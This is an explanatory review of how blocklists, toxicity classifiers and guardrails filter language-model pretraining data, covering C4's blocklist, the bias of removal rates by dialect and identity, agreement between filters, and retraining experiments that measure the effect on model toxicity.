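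The blocklist also affected how T5 processes words. T5 splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and its developers drew the English part of that vocabulary from the cleaned corpus. Because no page in that corpus contained the word "sex", the vocabulary has no single piece for it, and T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

An auditor who scanned C4 with the same list would find no flags, because the cleaning removed every page with a listed word. The corpus would look clean, and the auditor could not tell from the scan that medical pages were missing.

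### Pages that mention sexual orientation

Dodge and colleagues next looked for 22 identity terms and their variants in the removed pages. For each term they calculated the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) between mentioning the term and being removed:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{removed} \mid \text{term})}{P(\text{removed})}$$

A PMI of zero means that the list removes pages containing the term at the overall rate of 7.6%. If it removed 30% of those pages, about four times the overall rate, the PMI would be about 2, using base-2 logarithms.

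Terms for sexual orientation had the highest PMI, above those for race and ethnicity. The sexual orientation terms included "heterosexual" as well as "lesbian", "gay", "homosexual" and "bisexual", so their high PMI may be partly because pages about sexuality of any kind tend to contain words on the blocklist.

The researchers then read samples of removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The percentages are consistent with samples of 50 pages for each word, which would put the true figures between about 13% and 35% for "lesbian" and between 24% and 50% for "gay".

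Most of the removed pages in these samples were therefore what the list was supposed to catch. For these two words, the list was more accurate than the clusters might suggest. But its mistakes still fell heavily on pages about sexual orientation, because it removed those pages much more often than others.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran the same list, along with other filters, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. Because the percentages cover only flagged sentences, they are not removal rates for the web as a whole.

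### Whose English the list removed

Dodge and colleagues considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to work out who wrote each page, so they estimated its dialect instead. They used a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data on race and ethnicity. The model had learned which words go with African American, Hispanic-aligned and White-aligned English, plus a fourth category originally meant for Asian-aligned English. It gives each page a probability for each category, and they assigned the page to the most probable one.

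| Dialect label | Pages the list removed | Share of the pages in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |

The blocklist was almost seven times as likely to remove a page labelled African American English as one labelled White-aligned. Some of this gap may come from how the pages were labelled, though. The tweet model infers dialect from words, and the blocklist includes a spelling of the n-word that Black speakers have reclaimed. That word alone could cause a page to be both labelled African American English and removed, whoever wrote it.

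### African American English in 12 corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same tweet model to 12 corpora, including C4 with and without the blocklist. They call the dialect African American Language. The table shows most of the corpora they scanned in full.

| Corpus | Documents labelled African American English | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
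| RefinedWeb | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 2,684 | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

The two counts for C4 imply that the blocklist removed 37% of the pages with this label, close to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported. But the label was already rare without the blocklist, at about one page in 900, compared with one in 1,300 with it. Most of the scarcity must come from what is on the web, what Common Crawl collects, or C4's other rules.

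Dropping the word list doesn't solve the problem either. FineWeb, a newer corpus, was filtered by blocking web addresses instead, and only 0.03% of the documents in a sample had the label. FineWeb differs from C4 in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of either filter.

All of these figures depend on the tweet model, and Deas and colleagues found that it often mislabels web pages. They asked three native speakers of African American English, all with training in linguistics or computational linguistics, to read 1,054 texts from the two versions of C4. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the model had given a 50–60% probability of being African American English, but in only 23% of those it had given a probability of 90% or more. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

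Grammar provides better evidence that the blocklist affects the dialect itself. Deas and colleagues used a second program to look for 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All of them were rarer after filtering. This program doesn't depend on slang or swearing, although the researchers ran it only on pages that the tweet model had rated at least 30% likely to be in the dialect.

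The readers also thought that 51% of the texts remaining in C4 with features of the dialect were unlikely to have come from a native speaker. Most of those seemed not to be written by humans, and the rest included social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. About 12% of the C4 pages labelled African American English shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to everyday speech.

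The readers judged 28.9% of the dialect texts left in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce and said 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both rates were higher in the version without the blocklist, so the list did remove some unpleasant material, but it missed misspellings such as "fuk" and words censored with asterisks. The readers barely agreed about what was inappropriate. Their agreement on stereotypes was no better than chance, so the 24.5% is closer to an average of three people's opinions than to a measurement of the text.

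Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on text from another web corpus, RedPajama-v2. They compared equal numbers of documents that the tweet model had labelled African American English and White-aligned, each with a probability of at least 80%. Thirteen filters gave the African American English documents lower average scores, making them more likely to be deleted. These documents were about a third shorter on average, so length can't explain why a rule that deletes any document containing a listed word would remove them more often.

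The readers had found the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 texts with such high probabilities, which weakens the result. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, some filters may have been giving low scores to lists of search terms, as a quality filter should. In a further test on texts from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters rated transcripts of real African American speech above lyrics and tweets. That test had no White-aligned speech for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the filters penalise the dialect when people speak it naturally.

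### Losing pages without a rude word

Filters that don't use a list of sensitive words can also remove some people's writing more than others'. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites and extracted each site's topic, its location and, for individuals, the owner's occupation. They then applied ten filters for quality or English to another page from each site. They did not test C4's blocklist, but they tested the language detector that C4's developers used.

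Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. One language detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but full of product names or foreign place names, which lowered their scores. The low scores for Asia persisted when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and page length. They found no significant relationship between the scores and a country's gross domestic product.

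Every filter favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite because organisations can afford editors. One set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Filters that scored pages by their similarity to Wikipedia or other reference texts favoured prestigious occupations, but only slightly.

The study did not measure race or gender, because people state them less often on such pages and guessing would introduce errors. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some owners may be glad to have their pages left out of a training corpus. A removal rate does not separate these owners from those who lose something by being left out.

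### From missing text to a model's behaviour

Dodge and colleagues argue that models trained without these pages will work badly on text by and about minorities, and they classify the exclusion as an allocative harm. The first claim is plausible because a model would have less of this text to learn from, but they did not test it. Deas and colleagues, Lucy and colleagues, and Stranisci and colleagues also did not compare a model trained on C4 with one trained on the version made without the blocklist.

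The only test of a model in these studies concerns text that stayed in C4. Dodge and colleagues gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering version of T5, 294,000 questions that each required a choice between people of two ethnicities. In one, the choice was whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver, with no information to indicate the answer. Of the 15 ethnicities tested, the model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab".

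The researchers then counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a difference in the same direction as in the model's answers. But they chose the pair after seeing those answers, and with only two groups the directions would match by chance half the time. They acknowledge that they did not show a causal link.

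The blocklist could have helped some of the groups whose pages it removed. Dodge and colleagues found that most of the removed pages they read that mentioned "lesbian" were sexual or offensive, and a model trained on them might have associated lesbians with pornography more strongly. Adding more text in a dialect is not purely beneficial either. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, although those users would still need the chatbots to understand them.

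Deas and colleagues write that they examined pretraining data as a *potential* source of bias and did not evaluate bias in models. Later work sometimes treats the link from missing text to bad treatment as settled. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites Deas and colleagues on filtering and describes models' poor grasp of dialect as "a direct result of these upstream data deficits". *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) also cites their finding of scarcity, then tests how models continue real conversations in the dialect. Such a test can reveal a model's weakness but can't show whether a blocklist caused it. Dodge and colleagues have published both versions of C4, so the data for a retraining experiment exist, and researchers have run such experiments with other filters.

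## How the flags of different filters compare with human judgement

Researchers could study C4's blocklist because its developers named the list and described their filtering rules. Most developers disclose less. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and their training data, and identified eight types of methods for keeping harmful text out of a pretraining corpus.

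| Approach | What developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources | Train only on established collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT |
| Seeding | Start from pages that people have recommended, such as popular links on Reddit | GPT-3 |
| Quality classifier | Remove pages that look unlike a reference collection | Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that a trained model scores as toxic | Qwen |
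| Rules and word lists | Remove text that contains listed words | T5 (C4) |
| Blocked addresses | Remove pages from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Have people choose websites or label examples | BLOOM (ROOTS) |
| Safety policy | Filter according to an in-house policy | Gemini |

Trusted sources, seeding and quality classifiers select text for its origin or style, so they affect harmful text only indirectly. An outsider can't work out from a "safety policy" which sentences the developers removed, so it hardly counts as a method.

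According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, developers of BERT's generation didn't consider harmful text, others published their filters and results after prominent criticism of large language models in 2021, and most recent developers publish neither. The dates are approximate, because C4, a leading example of the more open period, is from 2019. But many recent reports certainly give little detail. Gemma's developers write that they used "both heuristics and model-based classifiers", without naming any. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of harm filtering in the reports on several other models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral. Olmo 3 and Apertus, which the survey doesn't cover, are better documented.

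Nobody outside a company can measure the accuracy of a filter that the company keeps private. Independent comparisons therefore use public filters, and the results may not hold for the filters used on the training data of leading commercial models.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program found people's names in the text and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people, drawn mainly from Wikidata, which supplied their gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

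Two of the filters were word lists, one from Shutterstock and one derived from Hatebase, a database of terms that internet users have reported as hate speech. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective API, profanity-check, and a classifier built with FastText software for Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo models. The other two were quality classifiers, one that removed pages unlike Wikipedia and one that removed pages unlike OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The table shows the share of names that each filter removed.

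| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| FastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
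| Quality (OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Each of the five harm filters removed women's names at least as often as the names of men of the same origin. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically make women more underrepresented. They are right about the direction, but the effect is small. Women's share of the names falls from 21.5% to 21.2% after filtering with Shutterstock's list, which removed the most of the five. The OpenWebText quality filter has a larger and opposite effect, and would raise women's share to 24.7%.

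We can't tell from removal rates whether a filter is making mistakes. Among the Western women whose names the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which was not in the top five before filtering. Some of the gap between women's and men's removal rates is therefore probably due to filters correctly finding sexual material.

The quality classifiers cannot replace a harm filter. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering than before.

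### What the word lists matched

The most frequent matches for Shutterstock's list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the test named a person, so some of the matches for "dick" may well have been the name Dick. The top five for the Hatebase list were "slave", "blacks", a slur for lesbians, "married to" and "of white".

The hate speech list may include the seemingly odd entry "married to" because of how Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) produced this version of it in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for terms from the full Hatebase list and collected 85.4 million tweets by people who had used them. They then paid workers to label about 25,000 randomly chosen tweets that contained a listed term. Most of the workers who read each tweet had to agree on its label. The workers labelled 5% of the tweets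 hate speech, 76% offensive but not hateful, and 16.6% neither. The last group included tweets with "charlie" and "bird", which are on the Hatebase list.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that a short, precise list is better than a long one, and published a more restricted version, which Stranisci and Hardmeier later tested. If the labelled tweets guided the choice of terms, the list may include "married to" because the phrase happened to occur in hateful tweets. On web pages about well-known people, it mostly matches biographies.

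The full list's flags have a precision of 5% for hate speech and about 81% for offensive language of any kind, so a list's accuracy depends on what it is meant to find. The labels can't be used to measure recall, because the workers read only tweets that contained a listed term.

### How far the classifiers overlap

Toxicity classifiers can take context into account, but two of them disagreed about most of the sentences they flagged in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did, or about 950. The other 2,900 or so were flagged by only one program. If both programs are meant to find the same thing, at least one of them was wrong about each of those sentences.

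The filters may not be meant to find quite the same thing, and their overlap also depends on the cutoffs. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences at a cutoff of 0.8, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of those. A high cutoff selects the most blatant cases, on which programs tend to agree. At a lower cutoff, Perspective would flag more sentences, and profanity-check would probably flag a smaller share of them.

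### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is misleading when flags are rare, because two filters that flag almost nothing will agree about nearly every sentence. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose filters A and B each flag 50 of the same 1,000 sentences, and their flags overlap on 10 sentences.

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
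| A doesn't flag | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The filters agree on 920 sentences, or 92%. But if each had picked its 50 sentences at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5% anyway (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

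Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues used kappa to compare four pretraining filters with three *guardrails*, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use. The filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's FastText classifier, and HateBERT, a language model trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came from an academic safety benchmark. All seven processed more than 300,000 sentences from Common Crawl.

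Among the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed most, with a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard's agreement was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Shutterstock's list was the only filter that agreed notably with the guardrails, at about 0.50 with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The list was written to clean up search suggestions, yet it matched those two modern guardrails better than Llama Guard did. The guardrails may be responding to individual words, as Stranisci and colleagues suggest, or they may be built to catch sexual content, which is most of what the list finds.

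HateBERT's low kappa is less informative because HateBERT flagged only about 0.1% of the sentences in the comparison of groups, while MD-Judge flagged around a third. Even if MD-Judge had flagged every sentence that HateBERT did, their kappa would have been about 0.004. HateBERT may have flagged so few because the audit used its default cutoff. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) chose a cutoff of 0.05 when they tuned it for web pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining*.

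Each guardrail also flagged some sentences that all four filters had passed, from 3,921 to 10,800 out of 257,210. More than two thirds of those flagged by Llama Guard concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters is designed to detect. But MD-Judge put three quarters of those it flagged, or 2,948 sentences, in its category for toxicity and the portrayal of groups, which several of the filters are designed to detect. Kappa can't show whether the filters missed these sentences or MD-Judge flagged them wrongly.

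### Flag rates for different groups

Stranisci and colleagues also compared how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| FastText (Dolma) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
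| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Shutterstock's list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people and women much more often than those about cisgender people and men. The other three filters showed little difference, and the Hatebase list flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people. MD-Judge flagged 23.8% of the sentences about non-binary people, a lower rate than for men. So the paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups is too broad.

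Stranisci and colleagues describe these as sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so one filter's rate can be high simply because the others flagged little. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, A and B. Together, the filters flag 100 sentences about A and 200 about B. Shutterstock's list flags 77 of those about A and 97 of those about B. Its rate among flagged sentences is therefore 77% for A and 48.5% for B, close to the real figures for transgender and cisgender people. But across the whole crawl, the list flags a smaller share of the sentences about A (0.77%) than of those about B (0.97%).

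If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' published rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 77% for men, 77% for cisgender people and 93% for women. Either the calculation included sentences without flags or it left out some flags, and correcting it could change the comparison between groups. There is other evidence that the list affects groups unevenly. Dodge and colleagues found that it removed pages mentioning sexual orientation from C4 at a higher rate than pages overall.

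The audit's most extreme result was for sentences about Central Americans. Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while FastText flagged only 8.1%. Rates this close to 100% suggest that many of the sentences were near-copies, perhaps from sexual adverts on a few websites. The confidence intervals assume that each sentence is independent, so if many were near-copies, the intervals are too narrow and the finding about the region is less certain than it appears.

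### What two readers would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues had two undergraduate linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged, which, taken at face value, means that most of the filters' flags were wrong.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the share of flagged sentences that readers would keep. One is that the researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. These disputed sentences are probably milder than those that every system flags, and if so, including more of them raises the share. Suppose readers would remove half of the undisputed sentences but only one in twenty of the disputed ones. They would keep 72.5% of all flagged sentences if half were disputed, and 90.5% if 90% were disputed.

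The two readers also often disagreed. They gave the same answer for 85% of the 500 sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, which is high because both readers wanted to keep most sentences. If they wanted to remove about equally many, each would have removed around 83 sentences, and they would have agreed on removing only about 46 and split on 75. With more splits than agreed removals, the 88.5% depends heavily on how the splits were counted, which the paper doesn't explain.

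The students were asked "Would you remove this document?" and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it, which is different from asking whether a sentence is hateful or sexual. All three guardrails flagged a sentence advertising call girls in Hyderabad, but it was marked to be kept because, as one reader put it, "some sex worker could feel unrepresented". A guardrail that looks for sexual services was right to flag that sentence, but the flag counts as a mistake in the 91.3%.

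Other cases are clearer errors. FastText flagged a sentence on how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, but a reader would have kept it so that people with warts didn't lose health information. The readers' most common reason for keeping a sentence was practical information, with 76 cases, followed by political viewpoints, with 54. They cited hate speech or discrimination as a reason for removal in only 14 cases.

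Stranisci and colleagues call the reading a first pass. It is good evidence that people want to keep much of what these filters flag, but it doesn't measure any filter's precision.

### Asking whether a page promotes harm

Mendu and colleagues, at Microsoft, asked a more specific question by separating pages that promote a harm from pages that discuss it, such as a news report on a riot or advice on recovering from an eating disorder. Two specialists, each with more than five years' experience assessing such content, labelled 491 web pages. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which is similar to kappa), was 0.77, well above the students' 0.46, though the tasks and texts were different.

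By these labels, Perspective flagged 51% of the pages that promote harm (its recall), and 80% of the pages it flagged did promote harm (its precision). These figures are for a cutoff of 0.4, applied to the highest-scoring stretch of 500 characters on each page.

Perspective's precision would be lower on the open web, where harmful pages are rarer. Up to a third of the labelled pages promoted harm, compared with between 2.1% and 4.1% of pages in the web corpora that Mendu and colleagues analysed with their own classifier. How far precision would fall depends on which harmless pages Perspective wrongly flagged, which the published figures don't show. If 3% of pages were harmful, precision would be about 19% with the mistakes spread evenly over all harmless pages. It would be nearer 70% if the mistakes were all pages that discuss a harm, because such pages were far more common in the test than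 on the web.

Perspective's recall on the web could be lower than the reported 51%. The researchers drew most of the test pages from about 50,000 candidates that GPT-4o had selected from a million random pages, so harmful pages that GPT-4o overlooked had little chance of being included.

Mendu and colleagues' own screen, a set of written instructions for GPT-4o, did better, with a precision of 87% and a recall of 79%. When they gave the same instructions to other models, recall fell to between 3% and 55%. The error rates of such a screen therefore apply only to the model it was tested on. The screen was also weaker on hate and violence, where it confused news reports of hateful statements with the statements themselves.

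### Checking the word lists themselves

Researchers also use word lists to measure bias, and a bad list can distort the result without flagging anything. These "seed" lists stand for concepts such as women, unpleasantness or domestic work, and researchers use them to measure how closely two concepts are linked in a body of text. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 widely cited papers. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier bias research, and some gave no reason for their choice of words.

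Several word lists contained terms that predetermined the result. A list of terms for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so any text would appear to link women with housework. A list of terms for ugliness, which paid crowd workers had checked, included "fat" and "wrinkled". Census-based lists of Black and white Americans' surnames both contained "Harris" and "Robinson".

Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by training simple language models on two sets of book reviews, one of romances and the other of history and biography. These models represent words as numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. The researchers then measured how close six published lists of words for women came to a list of unpleasant words. The two sets of reviews differed clearly with some of the lists but hardly at all with others, so a scholar asking which genre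 portrays women more negatively could get a different answer depending on the list.

Another test measured how well a pair of word lists can be told apart. It ranked the whole vocabulary along the line separating the two lists and scored the gap between the lists' average positions from 0 to 1. The career and family lists scored 0.93, but the lists of Black and white surnames scored 0.05, which makes them useless for measuring racial bias in the text tested.

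van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated Antoniak and Mimno's work with new code because the original code wasn't public. Most of the results held, including the wide variation between lists of words for women. Antoniak and Mimno had also found that one common method captures the difference between two lists less well when the lists are more alike, and reported similar trends in their other texts. But in the replication, this pattern was almost absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews. A rule for choosing good lists therefore has to be tested on the text in question.

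Antoniak and Mimno recommend finding out where a list came from, examining its words, comparing its results with those of alternative lists, and publishing the full list with reasons. The same steps would help with a blocklist. An auditor could also read a sample of each term's matches in the corpus to be screened, which would quickly have shown the problem with "married to".

### What a sound validation needs

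To measure both kinds of error, an auditor has to draw random samples of flagged and unflagged text from the corpus to be screened. The unflagged sample takes more reading. In the invented corpus described earlier, 4,000 of the 964,300 unflagged documents are harmful, so a random thousand will contain about four harmful documents, and finding a hundred would mean reading about 24,000. An auditor can reduce the reading by oversampling documents that a second classifier scores highly, as long as they then weight each sampled document by the number of documents it represents.

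Several people should read each text, including members of the groups it mentions. Davidson and colleagues found that their labellers tended to mark racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. A filter that let hatred of women through would still look accurate when tested against those labels. Readers should say whether the text is what the filter is meant to find and, separately, whether they would remove it. The auditor should publish how often the readers disagreed and how split decisions were counted.

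Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Davidson and colleagues' classifier had a precision of 91% across its three categories, but only 44% for hate speech. Overall accuracy can also hide errors about particular groups, so the auditor needs to know, for each group, what share of harmless sentences about it the screen flags and what share of abusive ones it misses.

Flag rates can't replace these figures. If 10% of sentences about one group and 2% of sentences about another are abusive, a perfect filter will flag sentences about the first group five times as often. Estimating a false positive rate to within five percentage points takes up to about 385 randomly chosen harmless sentences for each group. The two students read 500 sentences for all groups together.

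## Removing flagged text and retraining the model

The most direct way to test whether flagged text affects a model is to delete the text and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers rarely do this with language models because each comparison takes a full training run.

### Twenty-eight models

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 language models on different versions of two corpora. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The corpora were C4 without its blocklist and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, code and medical papers.

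For the toxicity experiments, the researchers scored every document with Perspective API and removed those above a cutoff, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also trained one model on C4 with the original blocklist applied and another on C4 without its *least* toxic documents.

They tested each model in three ways. To measure how toxic its output was, they gave it prompts and had Perspective score many continuations of each. To measure how well it recognized toxicity, they trained it further on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and tested it on new ones. Finally, they trained it to answer questions and tested it on about 30 datasets. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

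| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Pages with a blocklisted word | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not reported |
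| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The figures for toxic output match the average percentage change on three tests. In one of them, each model wrote 25 continuations of each harmless snippet of web text. The chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 41.8% without a filter to 19.8% with the strictest one. Toxic output fell steadily as the cutoff came down, which is good evidence that flagged text contributes to it. However, Longpre and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

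The filtered models were also worse at recognising toxicity, which matters to developers who want to use them for moderation. The model trained without the least toxic text did best at that task. Most question-answering scores also fell, though Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some of this drop may come from training on less data overall.

The blocklist row describes an experiment close to the one missing from the studies of C4. Filtering with the list removed 21% of the data, the same share of tokens that Dodge and colleagues had measured, and cut toxic output by about a quarter. Filtering with Perspective achieved nearly the same reduction by removing 14%, so the list removed 50% more text for a similar result. The experiment did not test whether the model became worse at handling text about gay people.

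The effect also differed between the two corpora. At a cutoff of 0.3, the filter removed about 39% of C4 and 40% of the Pile, but toxic output fell by 52% for C4 and only 31% for the Pile. This makes it hard to predict the reduction in toxic output from the amount of text flagged.

### Increases that a flag count would miss

Longpre and colleagues also tried a classifier that rated documents' quality against a reference collection of Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the low-rated documents raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. A flag count would have predicted little change, because high- and low-rated documents differed little in toxicity. Removing the highest-rated documents also raised toxic output, by 10%, so the first increase can't be explained simply by polished text being more toxic.

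These increases are less certain than they look, because Longpre and colleagues published two slightly different sets of results for the model trained on unfiltered C4. On prompts that name a gender, race or religion, 3.9% of its responses were toxic in one set and 3.4% in the other. The increases use 3.4% as the baseline. If the baseline were 3.9%, they would be about 3% to 6%.

Removing Wikipedia from the Pile raised toxic output by 4.2%, even though Wikipedia made up only 2.1% of the data. Removing a clean source makes the remaining data slightly more toxic on average, but even if Wikipedia had contained no flagged text, the share of the Pile scoring above 0.7 would have risen only from 9.2% to 9.4%. Most of the increase in toxic output came from one test, which used harmless prompts, so the increase could partly be due to chance.

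Counting flagged text would have predicted harm better for books, which had the most profane and sexual text of any source in the Pile. Removing books cut toxic output by 6.2%. Removing the Common Crawl web pages, which made up almost four times as much of the data, cut it by only 2.1%.

### When the filter is also the judge

The toxicity results are open to objection because Perspective's scores determined which documents to remove and which test prompts and outputs counted as toxic. If Perspective wrongly penalises some harmless sentences, a model trained without them will write fewer of them, and its toxicity score will improve.

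Suppose Perspective flags 100 of a model's outputs, of which 60 are abusive and 40 are harmless sentences about gay people. If filtering the training data halves both kinds, the model produces 30 fewer abusive outputs and 20 fewer harmless ones. Counting all 50 as toxic outputs prevented would overstate the filter's effect.

This arrangement was common. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool, and classed 29 as using it to filter training data and 61 as using it to evaluate language models. Perspective also supplied the toxicity labels for RealToxicityPrompts, the set of web snippets that Longpre and colleagues and many others used as prompts. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using the same tool to filter the data and grade the model hides the filter's errors.

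The objection doesn't account for the whole effect, because toxic output still fell by a quarter with the blocklist, and Perspective had no part in choosing what the blocklist removed. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, this time with its blocklist applied, after filtering it further with Perspective. They used much lower cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the 0.05 cutoff left only 22% of the documents. Human raters judged about 300 outputs from each model and also found the filtered models' text less toxic.

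However, the raters judged many of the outputs that Perspective scored highest to be harmless, including most of those scoring above 0.75 from the most heavily treated models. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", which triggers false alarms that Dixon and colleagues had traced to Wikipedia comments. The high share of harmless outputs is partly due to the models producing less abuse, which leaves false alarms as a larger share of what Perspective flags.

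Counts of flagged text can also differ widely between studies that use the same tool, so one study's figure is a poor predictor of what another team's scan would find. Welbl and colleagues report that 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or higher, while Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of their C4 data at the same cutoff. One reason is that the blocklist had already removed many pages from the version Welbl and colleagues scored. The two teams may also have measured shares differently, which would matter because long documents tend to score higher.

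Jigsaw retrained Perspective over time without letting users pin a version. According to Hartmann and colleagues, rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version reduced the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%. It also changed the ranking of 37 models on a well-known benchmark.

Researchers won't be able to repeat these measurements after Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw announced the shutdown in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* and won't help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare new classifiers with Perspective on the same texts, but not to grade a new model's output.

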